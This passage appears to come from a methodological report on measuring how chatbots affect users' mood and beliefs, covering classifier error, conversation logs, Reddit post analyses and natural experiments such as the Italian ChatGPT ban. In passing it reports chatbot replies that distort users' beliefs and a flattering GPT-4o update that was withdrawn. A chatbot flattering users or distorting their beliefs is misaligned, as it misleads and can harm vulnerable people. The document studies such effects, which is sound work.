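If the same rates applied to the 1.2 billion people who now use ChatGPT each week, about 1.8 million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent every week. This is a good reason for OpenAI to care how ChatGPT responds to them, but the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many would have been suicidal without it, and it may have helped some.

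OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis or mania can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.076% for severe reality distortion, though the numbers are almost the same. OpenAI counted users who showed symptoms during a week, while Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot did something that could distort a user's beliefs, whether or not the user was ill.

Converting between a rate per conversation and a rate per user requires knowing how the cases are distributed among users. Suppose people have 20 conversations a week on average and 1 in 1,300 conversations is severe. If each affected person has one such conversation, about 1.5% of users are affected in a week. If each has five, about 0.3% are. A rate per conversation therefore doesn't show whether many people have a brief problem or a few people have a serious one.

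### How classifier mistakes distort a rare rate

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it does not flag. When true cases are rare, even a classifier with very high specificity can flag more false cases than true ones.

If 1,000 of 1.3 million conversations (1 in 1,300) are true cases, a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of them. With 99.9% specificity, it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 1,299,000, or 1,299 conversations. Only 900 of the 2,199 flagged conversations, about 41%, are true cases. A company that counted every flagged conversation would report a rate more than twice the real one.

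If the company knows its classifier's error rates, it can correct the total:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate),

where the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

Anthropic's classifier rated only 0.076% of conversations severe. Even if every one of those ratings was wrong, its false-positive rate was at most about 0.076%, so its specificity must have been above 99.9%. But small differences in the false-positive rate below that limit still change the estimate of how many conversations were truly severe. Assuming 90% sensitivity, the true rate would be about 1 in 1,400 if the false-positive rate were 0.01%, and about 1 in 3,500 if it were 0.05%. To distinguish these possibilities directly, people would have to read tens of thousands of ordinary conversations, because they would expect only one false alarm per 10,000 in the first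 case and five in the second.

It is easier to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations, with the users' permission. Two hundred would be enough to estimate the share of correct flags to within about 7 percentage points. The sample wouldn't show how many cases the classifier missed, and users who give permission may have different conversations from those who don't.

Sampling error is a much smaller problem than classifier error in a study of this size. A rate of 0.076% in 1.5 million conversations is about 1,140 cases, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 6% of that count. A larger sample would reduce that margin but not the classifier's error rate.

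False alarms make changes in the number of true cases harder to track, even when error rates stay constant. In the example with 2,199 flags, a 10% rise in true cases would raise the number of flags by only 4%. Error rates may also change. If a new version of the chatbot writes more emphatically and the false-positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, flags rise by 12% with no change in the number of true cases.

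Classifiers can also flag long conversations by mistake more often than short ones. In the trial with MIT, Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on each message and counted a conversation as positive if any message was. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 message in 1,000, it will wrongly flag about 1% of conversations with 10 messages and 9.5% of those with 100. People who talk to a chatbot at length would then appear more emotional even if they weren't.

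The researchers tested this with an adjusted score. For a conversation with N classified messages, of which m were flagged, they calculated the chance that a random selection of K messages would include at least one flagged message:

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. This puts long and short conversations on a similar footing. The heaviest users' scores fell somewhat relative to other people's, but the overall pattern remained. For conversations on the live product, a model judged each one as a whole, which avoids this particular calculation but still gives the model more text to misread in a long conversation.

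### Changes in what people talk about

The overall rate of a problem can rise even if the problem becomes no more common in any type of conversation. If 1% of personal conversations and 0.05% of all others show signs of distress, the overall rate rises from about 0.10% to 0.12% when personal conversations grow from 5% to 7% of the total.

| | Rate of distress | Share of conversations before | Share of conversations after |
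|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| Other | 0.05% | 95% | 93% |
| Overall rate of distress | | 0.0975% | 0.1165% |

The overall rate rises by 19% because people with the same level of distress as before have started asking ChatGPT about their private lives as well as their work. A journalist might misreport this as a rise in distress among ChatGPT users.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of change. If w is a topic's share of conversations and r is the rate within it, the change in the overall rate is

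Σ (change in w) × (average r) + Σ (change in r) × (average w),

where each average is taken over the two periods. The first sum is the effect of the changing mix, and here it accounts for the entire rise. The second is the effect of changes within topics, and here it is zero.

The mix of conversation topics can change quickly around an election. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis, published in mid-October, of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. On Election Day, those shares were about 10% and more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), so the share about elections had grown about tenfold within weeks. If people sound more anxious or angry when they discuss elections,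 the average tone of all conversations would have worsened that day even if nobody's mood had changed.

Estimates depend on definitions as much as on timing. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations, less than a tenth of Anthropic's figure, apparently because it treats politics as one narrow topic among 189. Its comparison between states is more useful than its overall estimate. The share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May. This suggests that the elections caused the increase, because a change in Claude or in national news would have affected states without primaries too.

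Comparisons between years can go wrong for the same reason. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* cites Anthropic's estimate that election-related activity reached just over 1% of use in the weeks before the 2024 US election. The 2026 figure is about five times as high, but this doesn't show that the share grew fivefold, because the two figures cover different kinds of use over different periods. The 2024 figure covers several weeks and includes software that other companies built on Claude, while the 2026 figure covers one day on Claude's own app.

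Election figures are more useful for estimating exposure, the main unknown in moving from experiments to a population (see the earlier section on persuasion). In the October analysis, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations. That is at most 25 conversations in the sample, so the estimate is rough. Anthropic later found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on prominent contests. Voters know less about these races and measures, and the largest effect in the election experiments described earlier was on a ballot measure. Influence could therefore be larger on votes that few people follow, even if the average rate is low.

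### A rise in distortion during 2025

Sharma and colleagues report the trend that is hardest to interpret. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

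A change in topics explains at most part of the rise. Personal subjects became more common, but distortion also became more common within the six riskiest subjects. This check is useful, though it can't rule out a change in the mix of conversations within a subject. For example, "Relationships" covers both a request for a wedding toast and a message from someone whose marriage is collapsing.

The rise may also reflect a change in who gave ratings and why. Suppose 1,000 people rate a conversation in a month, 600 of them because Claude made a basic mistake, and 20 of the other 400 conversations involve distortion. If a better model halves the number of mistakes, only 700 people leave ratings, and the share with distortion rises from 2% to 2.9% although the number is still 20. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and also suggest that users may have become more willing to reveal their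 vulnerability.

The new models may have contributed, but the rate rose over months. If the models had simply behaved worse from release, it should have jumped within days. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any single cause, and the evidence would not support doing so. Labelling a random sample of all conversations each month with the same classifier, and saving only the totals, would have avoided the bias from who chooses to give ratings without requiring Anthropic to keep the text for longer.

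### Why the tone of a message is not a mood

People write to a chatbot to get something done, and the task determines much of the tone. A man whose father died last week may ask for a spreadsheet formula in neutral words, and a cheerful novelist may spend the evening on a suicide scene. Phang and colleagues instructed their classifiers to ignore fiction that users asked for help with, which keeps the novelist's scene from being counted as distress but doesn't help detect the man's grief.

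Tone also depends on what people feel able to tell a chatbot. If users come to trust ChatGPT with their troubles, the share of sad messages will rise even if their lives are no sadder. News reports about a data leak could have the opposite effect.

Many classifiers partly measure the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's. In the trial with MIT, the engaging voice showed more signs of emotion than the neutral voice, but the people talking to it did not clearly show more. A company that combined both sets of signs into one score would have reported more emotional conversations after switching to the engaging voice, even though what its users said had changed little or not at all. Sharma and colleagues' scale for reality distortion also mainly measures what Claude does, so it is a good measure of how often users encounter something risky but a weaker measure of what they believe.

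Even when a classifier labels a user's feelings correctly, the label doesn't show what caused them. In Anthropic's pilot, researchers at Oxford found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer. Claude's warmth may have cheered people up, or friendly people may have drawn friendlier replies. The order of the messages could help separate these explanations, but users who thank Claude at the end have often been pleasant from the beginning.

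Huge samples make these problems more dangerous. Suppose the tone of a person's messages correlates with mood at 0.2, and a new version lowers mood by 0.03 SD. If tone changes only because mood does, it falls by 0.2 × 0.03, or 0.006 SD. By the two-group rule, a comparison with 436,000 people in each group could detect that reliably, and a large company has far more users. But a slightly different mix of tasks, or a new version that prompts shorter replies, could easily change tone by as much. The company would get a highly significant result without knowing whether mood had anything to do with it.

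### People who are missing from the logs

People who stop using a chatbot no longer appear in its logs, and they often stop for reasons connected with how they feel. Imagine that 2,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 users show signs of distress. A new version distresses another 500, and then 1,000 of the 2,500 distressed users stop using it. In the next month's logs, 1,500 of the remaining 99,000 users show distress, so the measured rate has fallen from 2% to 1.5% even though the new version distressed 500 more people.

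The error can also make a good chatbot look bad. A woman who uses one to get through a divorce and stops when she feels better disappears from the logs. Users who are still struggling remain, so distress appears more common among long-term users.

To track people over time, Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the daily share of each heavy user's conversations that showed a given emotional sign. For most people the line was flat or falling, but a small group showed more emotional signs over time. The analysis included only people who used ChatGPT on at least 14 separate days, roughly half of the heavy users, so it provides little evidence about anyone who left sooner.

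Some of the decline may also come from people entering the group on a day when they had sent an exceptional number of voice messages. Many probably had something unusual going on, such as a crisis or a new enthusiasm for the feature. Their conversations would have become less emotional as life returned to normal, whether or not ChatGPT had any effect. The researchers note that tracking people only after they had become heavy users may bias the results.

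Companies also exclude some people on purpose. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI excluded messages from deleted and banned accounts, logged-out users, people under 18 and anyone who had opted out of having their conversations used for training from its large study of ChatGPT use. Most of these exclusions have good privacy reasons. But a rate for "users" then omits teenagers and people who delete their accounts, two groups in which an effect on mood would be especially worth finding.

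### Adding a comparison group

Comparing voice with text shows the risk of drawing causal conclusions from logs. In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most of Phang and colleagues' classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. But when the trial with MIT assigned people to voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice draws people into emotional conversations. The text chatbot showed more signs of emotion in its own messages than either voice version did. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

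A difference of 3 to 10 times is much larger than the effects that matter for an aggregate shift. If self-selection can produce most or all of that difference, statistical adjustment is unlikely to isolate an effect of a few hundredths of an SD, particularly since OpenAI lacks information on many of the ways its users differ. Phang and colleagues note that ChatGPT doesn't collect basic details such as gender.

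Logs are much more useful when the company has randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot. The main weakness of surveys in a live test is that some users don't respond, whereas logs cover everyone who keeps using the chatbot.

The company still has to calculate rates per person assigned to each version rather than per conversation. Suppose 100,000 people on the old version have 10 conversations each, and 1,000 of the million conversations are flagged, a rate of 0.10%. Another 100,000 people get a new version, like it better, and have 20 conversations each. Of those two million conversations, 1,500 are flagged, a rate of 0.075%. The new version looks safer per conversation, but it produced 50% more flagged conversations among the same number of people. Dividing by everyone assigned also keeps people who stopped using the product in the calculation, although the company won't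 know how they fared unless it contacts them.

The classifier must also be equally accurate on both versions, which is doubtful when their writing styles differ. Reviewers could check this by reading a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations from each version without knowing which was which. If the classifier proved equally accurate, the experiment would give a trustworthy estimate of how a version changes what happens in conversations. To learn whether it changed what users felt or believed afterwards, the company would still have to ask some of them.

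## Social media posts and sudden changes in service

Outsiders can't read a company's conversation logs, but they can read public posts about chatbots and look for dates when a company or government suddenly changed what people could use. Both sources are cheap and open to anyone. Their main weakness is that people post when they have something to say about a chatbot, and that can change while their mood stays the same.

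### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Reddit's ChatGPT forum, r/ChatGPT, opened the day after the product launched. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts that 89,346 people wrote there between December 2022 and November 2025.

The researchers drew topics from the posts themselves instead of choosing them in advance. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few building blocks called features. The network had 128 features but could use only four per post, which pushes each feature towards a single recognizable topic. A language model described each feature in words and decided, by majority vote over three attempts, which posts had it. The researchers dropped features that were generic, rare,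 or about images or product releases, leaving 86.

For each feature they calculated the daily share of posts, smoothed it over 30 days, and fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases:

share(t) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ max(0, t − τⱼ).

τⱼ is the date of release j. The term max(0, t − τⱼ) is zero until the release and then grows by one each day, so γⱼ is the change in slope at release j. The researchers refitted the line to 100 random resamples of the posts and called a change in slope stable if it appeared in at least half of the resamples.

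| Topic of post | Share in January 2023 | Later share | Stable upward bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) | 13 May 2024 |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) | 13 May 2024 |
| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% (November 2025) | None |
| AI consciousness | 1.5% | 2.8% (April 2025) | 30 July 2024 |
| Poetic prose, apparently AI-written | 1.0% | 6.8% (April 2025) | 30 July 2024 |

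OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so posts about therapy and attachment started rising faster at about that time. The two topics mostly appeared in separate posts. Of the 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, 364 were about both.

The dates are less certain than they look, because the trend line could bend only at the twelve release dates. OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT in April 2024, and if that had started the rise, the model would probably still have placed the bend at GPT-4o's release. Resampling the posts can't reveal such a mistake, because every resample uses the same twelve dates. Dai and colleagues mention the memory feature and make no formal causal claim. A stricter test would let the line bend on any day and check whether it still bent in mid-May.

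A drop in posts on other topics is unlikely to explain much of the rise in therapy posts' share. If the number of therapy posts had stayed constant, the forum would have had to lose about three quarters of its posts for their share to go from 0.7% to 3.0%, and total volume did not follow that trend.

Dai and colleagues treat the frequency of a topic as a measure of what users think is worth posting. Posts about programming became rarer over the three years, though people surely did not stop using ChatGPT to write code. They probably just stopped finding it remarkable. Similarly, more posts about therapy could mean that more people used ChatGPT as a therapist, or that the same number became willing to talk about it. The rise in these posts does not show harm either, since among posts in which people described ChatGPT's positive impact on them, the share about mental health grew from 14% before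 GPT-4o to 41% after it.

### An alert in October 2024

Dai and colleagues also tested whether someone watching the forum could have spotted the rise as it happened. An ordinary significance test, repeated every day, will eventually give a false alarm. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, instead uses sequential tests that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, here to 10%, however long they run. Each test checks whether a monitored feature's average level in new posts is more than 1.05 times its historical level. PuLSE also checks whether the current features still describe new posts well and learns a new set if they don't, which happened three times.

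When the researchers ran the method on the old posts in order, it raised an alert about therapy as early as 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

The alert date is a best case. With features learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, the method never raised an alert, and a broader feature about medical and psychological advice would have raised one later. The researchers also chose to track therapy already knowing what happened later. Someone choosing a topic in 2023 might have tracked cheating at school instead. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time as the therapy feature, and it is unclear whether anyone would have thought that alert important.

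OpenAI had already written about emotional reliance in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o. Outsiders would have learned from the alert that it was becoming more common. That would have been a good reason to start surveying users that autumn, when many people had not yet become attached to the model.

### Interrupted time series

The bending line is a simple form of interrupted time series, a method that compares what happened after an event with a continuation of the earlier trend. The usual version also allows for a sudden jump:

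Y(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D(t) + β₃(t − T)D(t) + error.

Y(t) is the average score on day t, T is the date of the event, and D(t) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. β₁ is the trend before the event, β₂ is the jump when it happens, and β₃ is the change in trend afterwards. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the event, that nothing else relevant happened at the same time, and that the same kinds of people kept posting. Researchers also have to account for the similarity between neighbouring days, or their margins of error will be too small.

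In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) applied the method to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with AI partners, to study OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. They scored 41,867 posts and comments with a word list that rates how pleasant each word is, from 0 to 1. Before the release, the average score had been rising by 0.00017 a day. It changed little immediately after the release, but then fell by 0.00033 a day. At those rates, the average two months after the release would be 0.03 lower than if the earlier trend had continued.

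The way the researchers collected the posts could explain part of the reversal. Reddit returns at most 1,000 posts per request, so in late 2025 they took the forum's highest-rated posts and its newest ones, then added other posts by the same users. The newest posts probably all date from after the GPT-5 release, while the older ones include a larger share of highly rated posts. Highly rated posts may well be more cheerful than ordinary ones. If so, the collected posts would have become less cheerful after the release even if the forum as a whole had not.

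Combining many events gives a more reliable answer than studying one. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed 30 occasions when a company changed or ended people's relationships with a chatbot. For example, Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and the companion app Soulmate shut down. For 19 of these events, the researchers collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the period from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software scored each post and comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and grief.

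Their model for event i is

expected score = baselineᵢ + βᵢt + λᵢ · x(t) + θᵢD(t) + ψᵢtD(t),

where t is 0 on the day of the change. The new part is x(t), the scores on the same day in three forums that the change did not directly affect: r/movies, r/mentalhealth and r/alexa. If an election makes all of Reddit anxious, these forums should show it and the model can allow for it. The model estimates all the jumps θᵢ together, which stops a noisy result from one small forum from having too much influence.

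On average, anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and the intensity of grief language rose immediately. Suicidal expression, loneliness and depression rose more when the company removed or restricted something people relied on for the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation.

These averages don't apply to chatbot updates in general. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut people off from the companion completely or drew a documented negative reaction. They did this to exclude routine updates, but it meant partly selecting events by the outcome they later measured. Their choice of comparison forums could instead lower the estimates. Somebody who has just lost a companion may well write about it in r/mentalhealth, and the model would then subtract some of the distress it was meant to detect. Two weeks is also too short to show whether the distress lasted.

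Researchers can check whether a jump is unusual by repeating the analysis at placebo dates. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did this for ChatGPT's launch, using 66 placebo dates. The placebo estimates were centred on zero, and the estimate for the real launch fell within their range. The spread of the placebo estimates shows how much the forum fluctuates, so the check doesn't rely on a formula for the margin of error. If the real estimate had been more extreme than all 66 others, the p-value would have been 1/67, or about 0.015. Researchers could run the same check on the GPT-5 release.

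### Anger at a product is not a change in mood

Many studies of social media posts measure what people think of a chatbot. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 forums. They used a language model to classify each post that mentioned a single AI model as positive, negative or neutral about that model. After the GPT-5 release, the share of positive posts about OpenAI's models fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points.

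The reaction to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was even worse, with negative posts up by 16 points, but much of the anger came from people who couldn't use it because the service was overloaded. The largest improvement followed Claude 4, mainly because a popular coding tool became widely available at the same time. Neither result is strong evidence about mood, since a programmer can be happy with the tool and unhappy in the rest of her life.

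App reviews have the same limitation. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI to the version of the app available at the time. They called a version a "shock" if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars. Negative reviews of shock versions contained only slightly more words expressing anger and sadness than negative reviews of other versions. Most complaints were about content filters, logging in, advertisements and declining quality, though a few people wrote about addiction or their mental health.

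Some of the shocks may be due to chance. If individual ratings have an SD of 1.5 stars, the averages of two versions with 50 reviews each will differ by more than 0.3 about a third of the time, even if users like both equally. The researchers also examined the language of only the negative reviews, so they could not tell whether an update made the average reviewer sound sadder.

Complaints can also lower the average tone of a forum without anyone feeling worse in general. In r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, threads about model changes and restrictions were 0.88 SD less pleasant than other threads. If such threads grew from 10% to 25% of the discussion, the average tone would fall by about 0.13 SD, even if the tone of each kind of thread stayed the same. The forum did shift in this direction after GPT-5's release, when people posted more about the update and shared far fewer pictures and creative prompts.

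Some people were plainly upset, and their distress matters whatever caused it. In the week after the GPT-5 release, 27% of posts in r/ChatGPT were complaints about the new model, the removal of GPT-4o or missing conversations. Dai and colleagues found that at least 30% of these complaints involved emotional engagement, although OpenAI classes only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as companionship or social-emotional. They see the gap as evidence of how much this use matters to people. It may also arise because people post when they feel strongly.

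Grief at losing a chatbot doesn't show whether having it was good or bad for someone. A man who mourns GPT-4o may have been happier with it than without it, or it may have replaced friends he would otherwise have kept, and he would grieve in either case. Like the trials that took chatbots away, a sudden removal measures the effect of losing the product after getting used to it.

Researchers could separate complaints from mood more clearly by reading what the same people write elsewhere. If members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI also became gloomier in their posts about gardening or football after August 2025, annoyance with OpenAI would be a less likely explanation for the change in tone.

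### Difference-in-differences

An interrupted time series uses a group's own past as the comparison. Difference-in-differences adds a second group that the event did not affect:

effect = (after − before in the affected group) − (after − before in the comparison group).

With many people and dates, researchers usually fit

Y(i,t) = aᵢ + bₜ + δ × affectedᵢ × afterₜ + error.

The term aᵢ accounts for each person's lasting differences from others, bₜ accounts for anything that affects everyone on a given date, and δ is the effect. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate depends on parallel trends, the assumption that both would have changed by the same amount without the event. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together beforehand, but not whether they would have continued to.

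In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method to study people who start posting about Replika. They found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected everything these people posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They compared the Replika users with people who posted about other chatbots, about voice assistants, or about neither, matched on earlier activity and language. The final analysis included 1,984 Replika users.

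Relative to the three comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts with signs of loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points, and the share with signs of suicidal thoughts by 0.61 to 1.39 points.

Most of the difference in loneliness seems to come from the comparison groups. On the study's measure of change, loneliness language hardly moved among Replika users (+0.03) but fell in all three other groups (−0.30 to −0.47). One possible reason is the matching. To find people in r/movies who sounded as lonely as Replika users, the researchers may have picked some who were going through an unusually bad year and then recovered, which would make Replika look harmful by comparison.

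The starting date can also mislead, because people choose when to join a forum. Someone might download Replika after a divorce and post about it the same week, and the divorce would then affect their posts throughout the following year. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (2026) shows a similar problem with web searches. People search more after getting a reply from a chatbot, but when the researchers used the standard comparison with equally active people, about 75% of this increase also appeared after timestamps at which nothing had happened. People tend to ask chatbots things during busy spells, when they would have searched more anyway.

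Many of a Replika user's later posts may be in Replika forums, where people often discuss loneliness. Leaving those posts out would show how much of the increase came from a change of topic.

### Outages, bans and free access

If an outside decision sets the date when access to a chatbot changes, researchers avoid the problem of people choosing when to start using it. This happened in Italy on 31 March 2023, when OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT after the country's data protection authority acted against the service over privacy.

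Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France. For two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian developers in companies or other organizations were about half as likely as usual to release new software. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly. Italians also used tools for getting around internet blocks more during the ban, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that other OpenAI-powered tools, such as GitHub Copilot, remained available. The ban therefore interrupted the use of AI much less than it might seem.

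No published study appears to have used the ban to measure mood or belief, and it would have been a poor test. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compares Italian developers with those in France and Portugal, warns that the users in each country may differ. A bigger problem is that the ban affected only one country. Suppose the gap in average mood between Italy and its neighbours typically shifts by 0.03 SD from one month to the next because of strikes, football or the weather. Surveying more Italians would not reduce these shifts, and the ban would have had to change the Italian average by about 0.08 SD to stand out from them reliably. If 5% of Italian adults were using ChatGPT at the time, their average mood would have had to change by about 1.7 SD.

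Outages are more frequent and nobody can plan around them, but they usually last only hours. They could affect people's mood that afternoon but not how lonely they have been over the past two weeks. If a fifth of regular users would have opened ChatGPT during an outage, and going without it changed their mood by 0.1 SD, the average change among regular users would be 0.02 SD. By the two-group rule, detecting that would take about 39,000 users and as many non-users, all reporting their mood during the outage. The measured change would also include irritation at a broken tool. No published study of mood or belief appears to have used a chatbot outage.

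Restrictions on companion apps are more promising because they last longer and affect people who care about the product. For example, Do and colleagues list Character.AI's October 2025 announcement that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November. Researchers could compare users who turned 18 shortly before the deadline with users who turned 18 a few months after it. The two groups are almost the same age and lived through the same winter, but only the younger group lost access. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD would take about 400 people in each group. The comparison would end as the younger group reached 18, and teenagers who had lied about their age would dilute the effect. But researchers could survey everyone in both groups, including those who never post, which would avoid the main weakness of studying forums.

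A government scheme that gives people free access to a premium chatbot would increase use, whereas the Italian ban reduced it. If the scheme started everywhere at once, it would have the same weakness as the ban. If it reached regions or schools in a random order, it would be close to an experiment, and those still waiting for access would be the comparison group. Many recipients would already be using a free version, so researchers would mostly be measuring the effect of a better chatbot or of heavier use. They would need to record how much use changed and start their surveys before the scheme began.

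### Who posts, and who writes the posts

The r/ChatGPT study covered 89,346 people, about one for every 13,000 of ChatGPT's current weekly users. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and those who post about a chatbot probably care about it more than most of its users do. These limits matter more for estimating how common a kind of use is than for spotting a new one.

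The people posting also change constantly. About half of each day's posts in r/ChatGPT came from people who had never posted there before, and the typical person posted only once in three years. A release can bring in a different crowd within days. Posts about DeepSeek grew from 119 before the R1 release to 2,253 after it, so comparing the two periods largely means comparing different people. Following the same individuals over time would solve this, but few people post often enough in one forum.

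AI writes some of the posts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues say they could not reliably identify AI-generated posts in their data. In r/ChatGPT, long poetic passages that appear to be AI-written reached 6.8% of posts in April 2025, and that figure excludes any AI-written posts in a plainer style. This is a particular problem for studying updates, because a new model can directly change a forum's tone. If a chatbot writes 7% of the posts and its new version sounds 0.5 SD more cheerful, the average tone rises by 0.035 SD even if nobody's mood changes.

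Even a post by a human may be a poor guide to how that person feels. Do et al. and Yuan et al. used software trained to recognize posts from forums such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, which it did with about 90% accuracy in tests. Those tests show that it can recognize how people write in those forums, but someone who writes that an update "killed" their companion may use the same words as someone in mourning. The software could therefore make more mistakes just after an update, when accuracy matters most.

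Earlier studies give further reason to doubt that posts reliably show mood. Facebook's 2012 experiment changed the words people posted without establishing that it changed their feelings. In the small trial of mindfulness chatbots, people's writing became more positive, but their own ratings of their mood did not clearly differ. A proper test would recruit people who post regularly and ask them about their mood every week for several months, including weeks when a chatbot changes. It would need to show that a person's posts become gloomier when that person's mood falls, not just that gloomy people write gloomy posts.

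### Effects on people who don't use chatbots

Public posts are especially weak evidence about spillover because they rarely show whether the writer has ever used a chatbot or lives with someone who uses one. A person who posts only about films may talk to ChatGPT every day.

A better design could follow Coviello and colleagues' study of rainfall and Facebook posts, which detected emotional spillover because rain in one city directly affected people there but not their friends elsewhere. Researchers could use a ban or shutdown in the same way if it clearly changed the mood of a chatbot's users in one country and they could then follow those users' friends abroad. They would need friendship records, which social media companies hold, and a way to rule out the friends' reactions to news about the ban.

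Measuring the effect on users' partners would also require a very large sample. If losing a chatbot changed users' mood by 0.05 SD and their partners' mood by a fifth as much, the effect on partners would be 0.01 SD, and detecting it would take about 157,000 partners in each group. Spillover is easier to find where the direct effect is large and researchers know who is close to whom. In the Character.AI example, researchers could survey the parents and siblings of users on either side of the age limit about their own mood and how much time the family spends together.

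## Who could run these measurements and be believed

The study designs that can detect the smallest shifts need what only the chatbot's maker has, such as control over who gets which version. The maker also has the most to lose from a bad result. Outsiders can be more impartial, but they usually have smaller samples or weaker comparisons.

### What a believable study needs

Researchers need access to the conversation logs and to records of which version each user was assigned, so they can check whether the groups were random and whether people got the intended version. To detect a shift of 0.03 SD, they also need thousands of people per group, even with excellent baseline data. Their income and careers should not depend on the answer. They have to publish a plan before they see any results, and somebody must have a duty to publish the results, whatever they are.

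A company with no duty to publish its results can mislead people without reporting a false number. Suppose a new style of reply raises loneliness by 0.03 SD, and a company tests it five times with 5,000 survey responses per group. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.02 SD, so the five will differ by chance. If the company releases only the most reassuring one, the published figure will average about 0.007 SD. A statistician who reanalysed the published data would get the same figure and find no error.

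No existing type of organization meets all of these conditions.

| Who runs the study | Can they randomize the live product? | Who holds the data | Who could block publication | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Yes | The company | The company | It chooses the outcomes and what to release |
| Company with academics | Yes, if the company agrees | Usually the company | Depends on the contract | The company can limit or end access |
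| Independent academics | No | The academics | Usually nobody outside the team | Small samples, or a substitute for the real product |
| Government institute | Only if a company agrees | The institute | The government | Ministers may want to attract AI companies |
| Survey organization | No | The organization | The organization or its client | It can't control or verify chatbot use |
| Regulator with legal powers | No, but it may be able to demand records | The company, then the regulator | The regulator, or a court | Slow, and limited to what the law covers |

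### How the existing studies were set up

In *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab report that MIT ran the four-week trial, with a registered plan and approval from an ethics board, while OpenAI alone analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. OpenAI's software kept the labels and discarded the text, which protected users but means that nobody can relabel the same conversations to check the results. The two organizations did not say in this announcement who paid for the trial or whether OpenAI could have stopped its publication.

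The study of distorted beliefs on Claude had authors from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, but it was largely the company's own work. Anthropic held the conversation data, and Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic designed and carried out all of the experimental analysis and wrote most of the paper, according to its list of contributions. Sharma and colleagues still published an unwelcome finding, that users gave high ratings to some of the conversations most likely to mislead them. Companies do sometimes release bad news about their products, but outsiders can't tell how much they keep back. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues write that scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish.

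The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, avoided this problem in its trials of warm and cold chatbots with the University of Oxford. The trials used Llama, a model that anyone can download, so no chatbot company had to supply data or agree to publication. One of the senior authors was also affiliated with Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models. People don't normally use a specially adjusted version of Llama, so Kirk and colleagues compared it with real products by having another model rate how strongly 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 sought a relationship with the user. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of 0.28 on a scale where 0 was unmodified Llama and 1 was their warmest version. Their warmest chatbot was therefore much warmer than most products of the time, but the milder settings were realistic.

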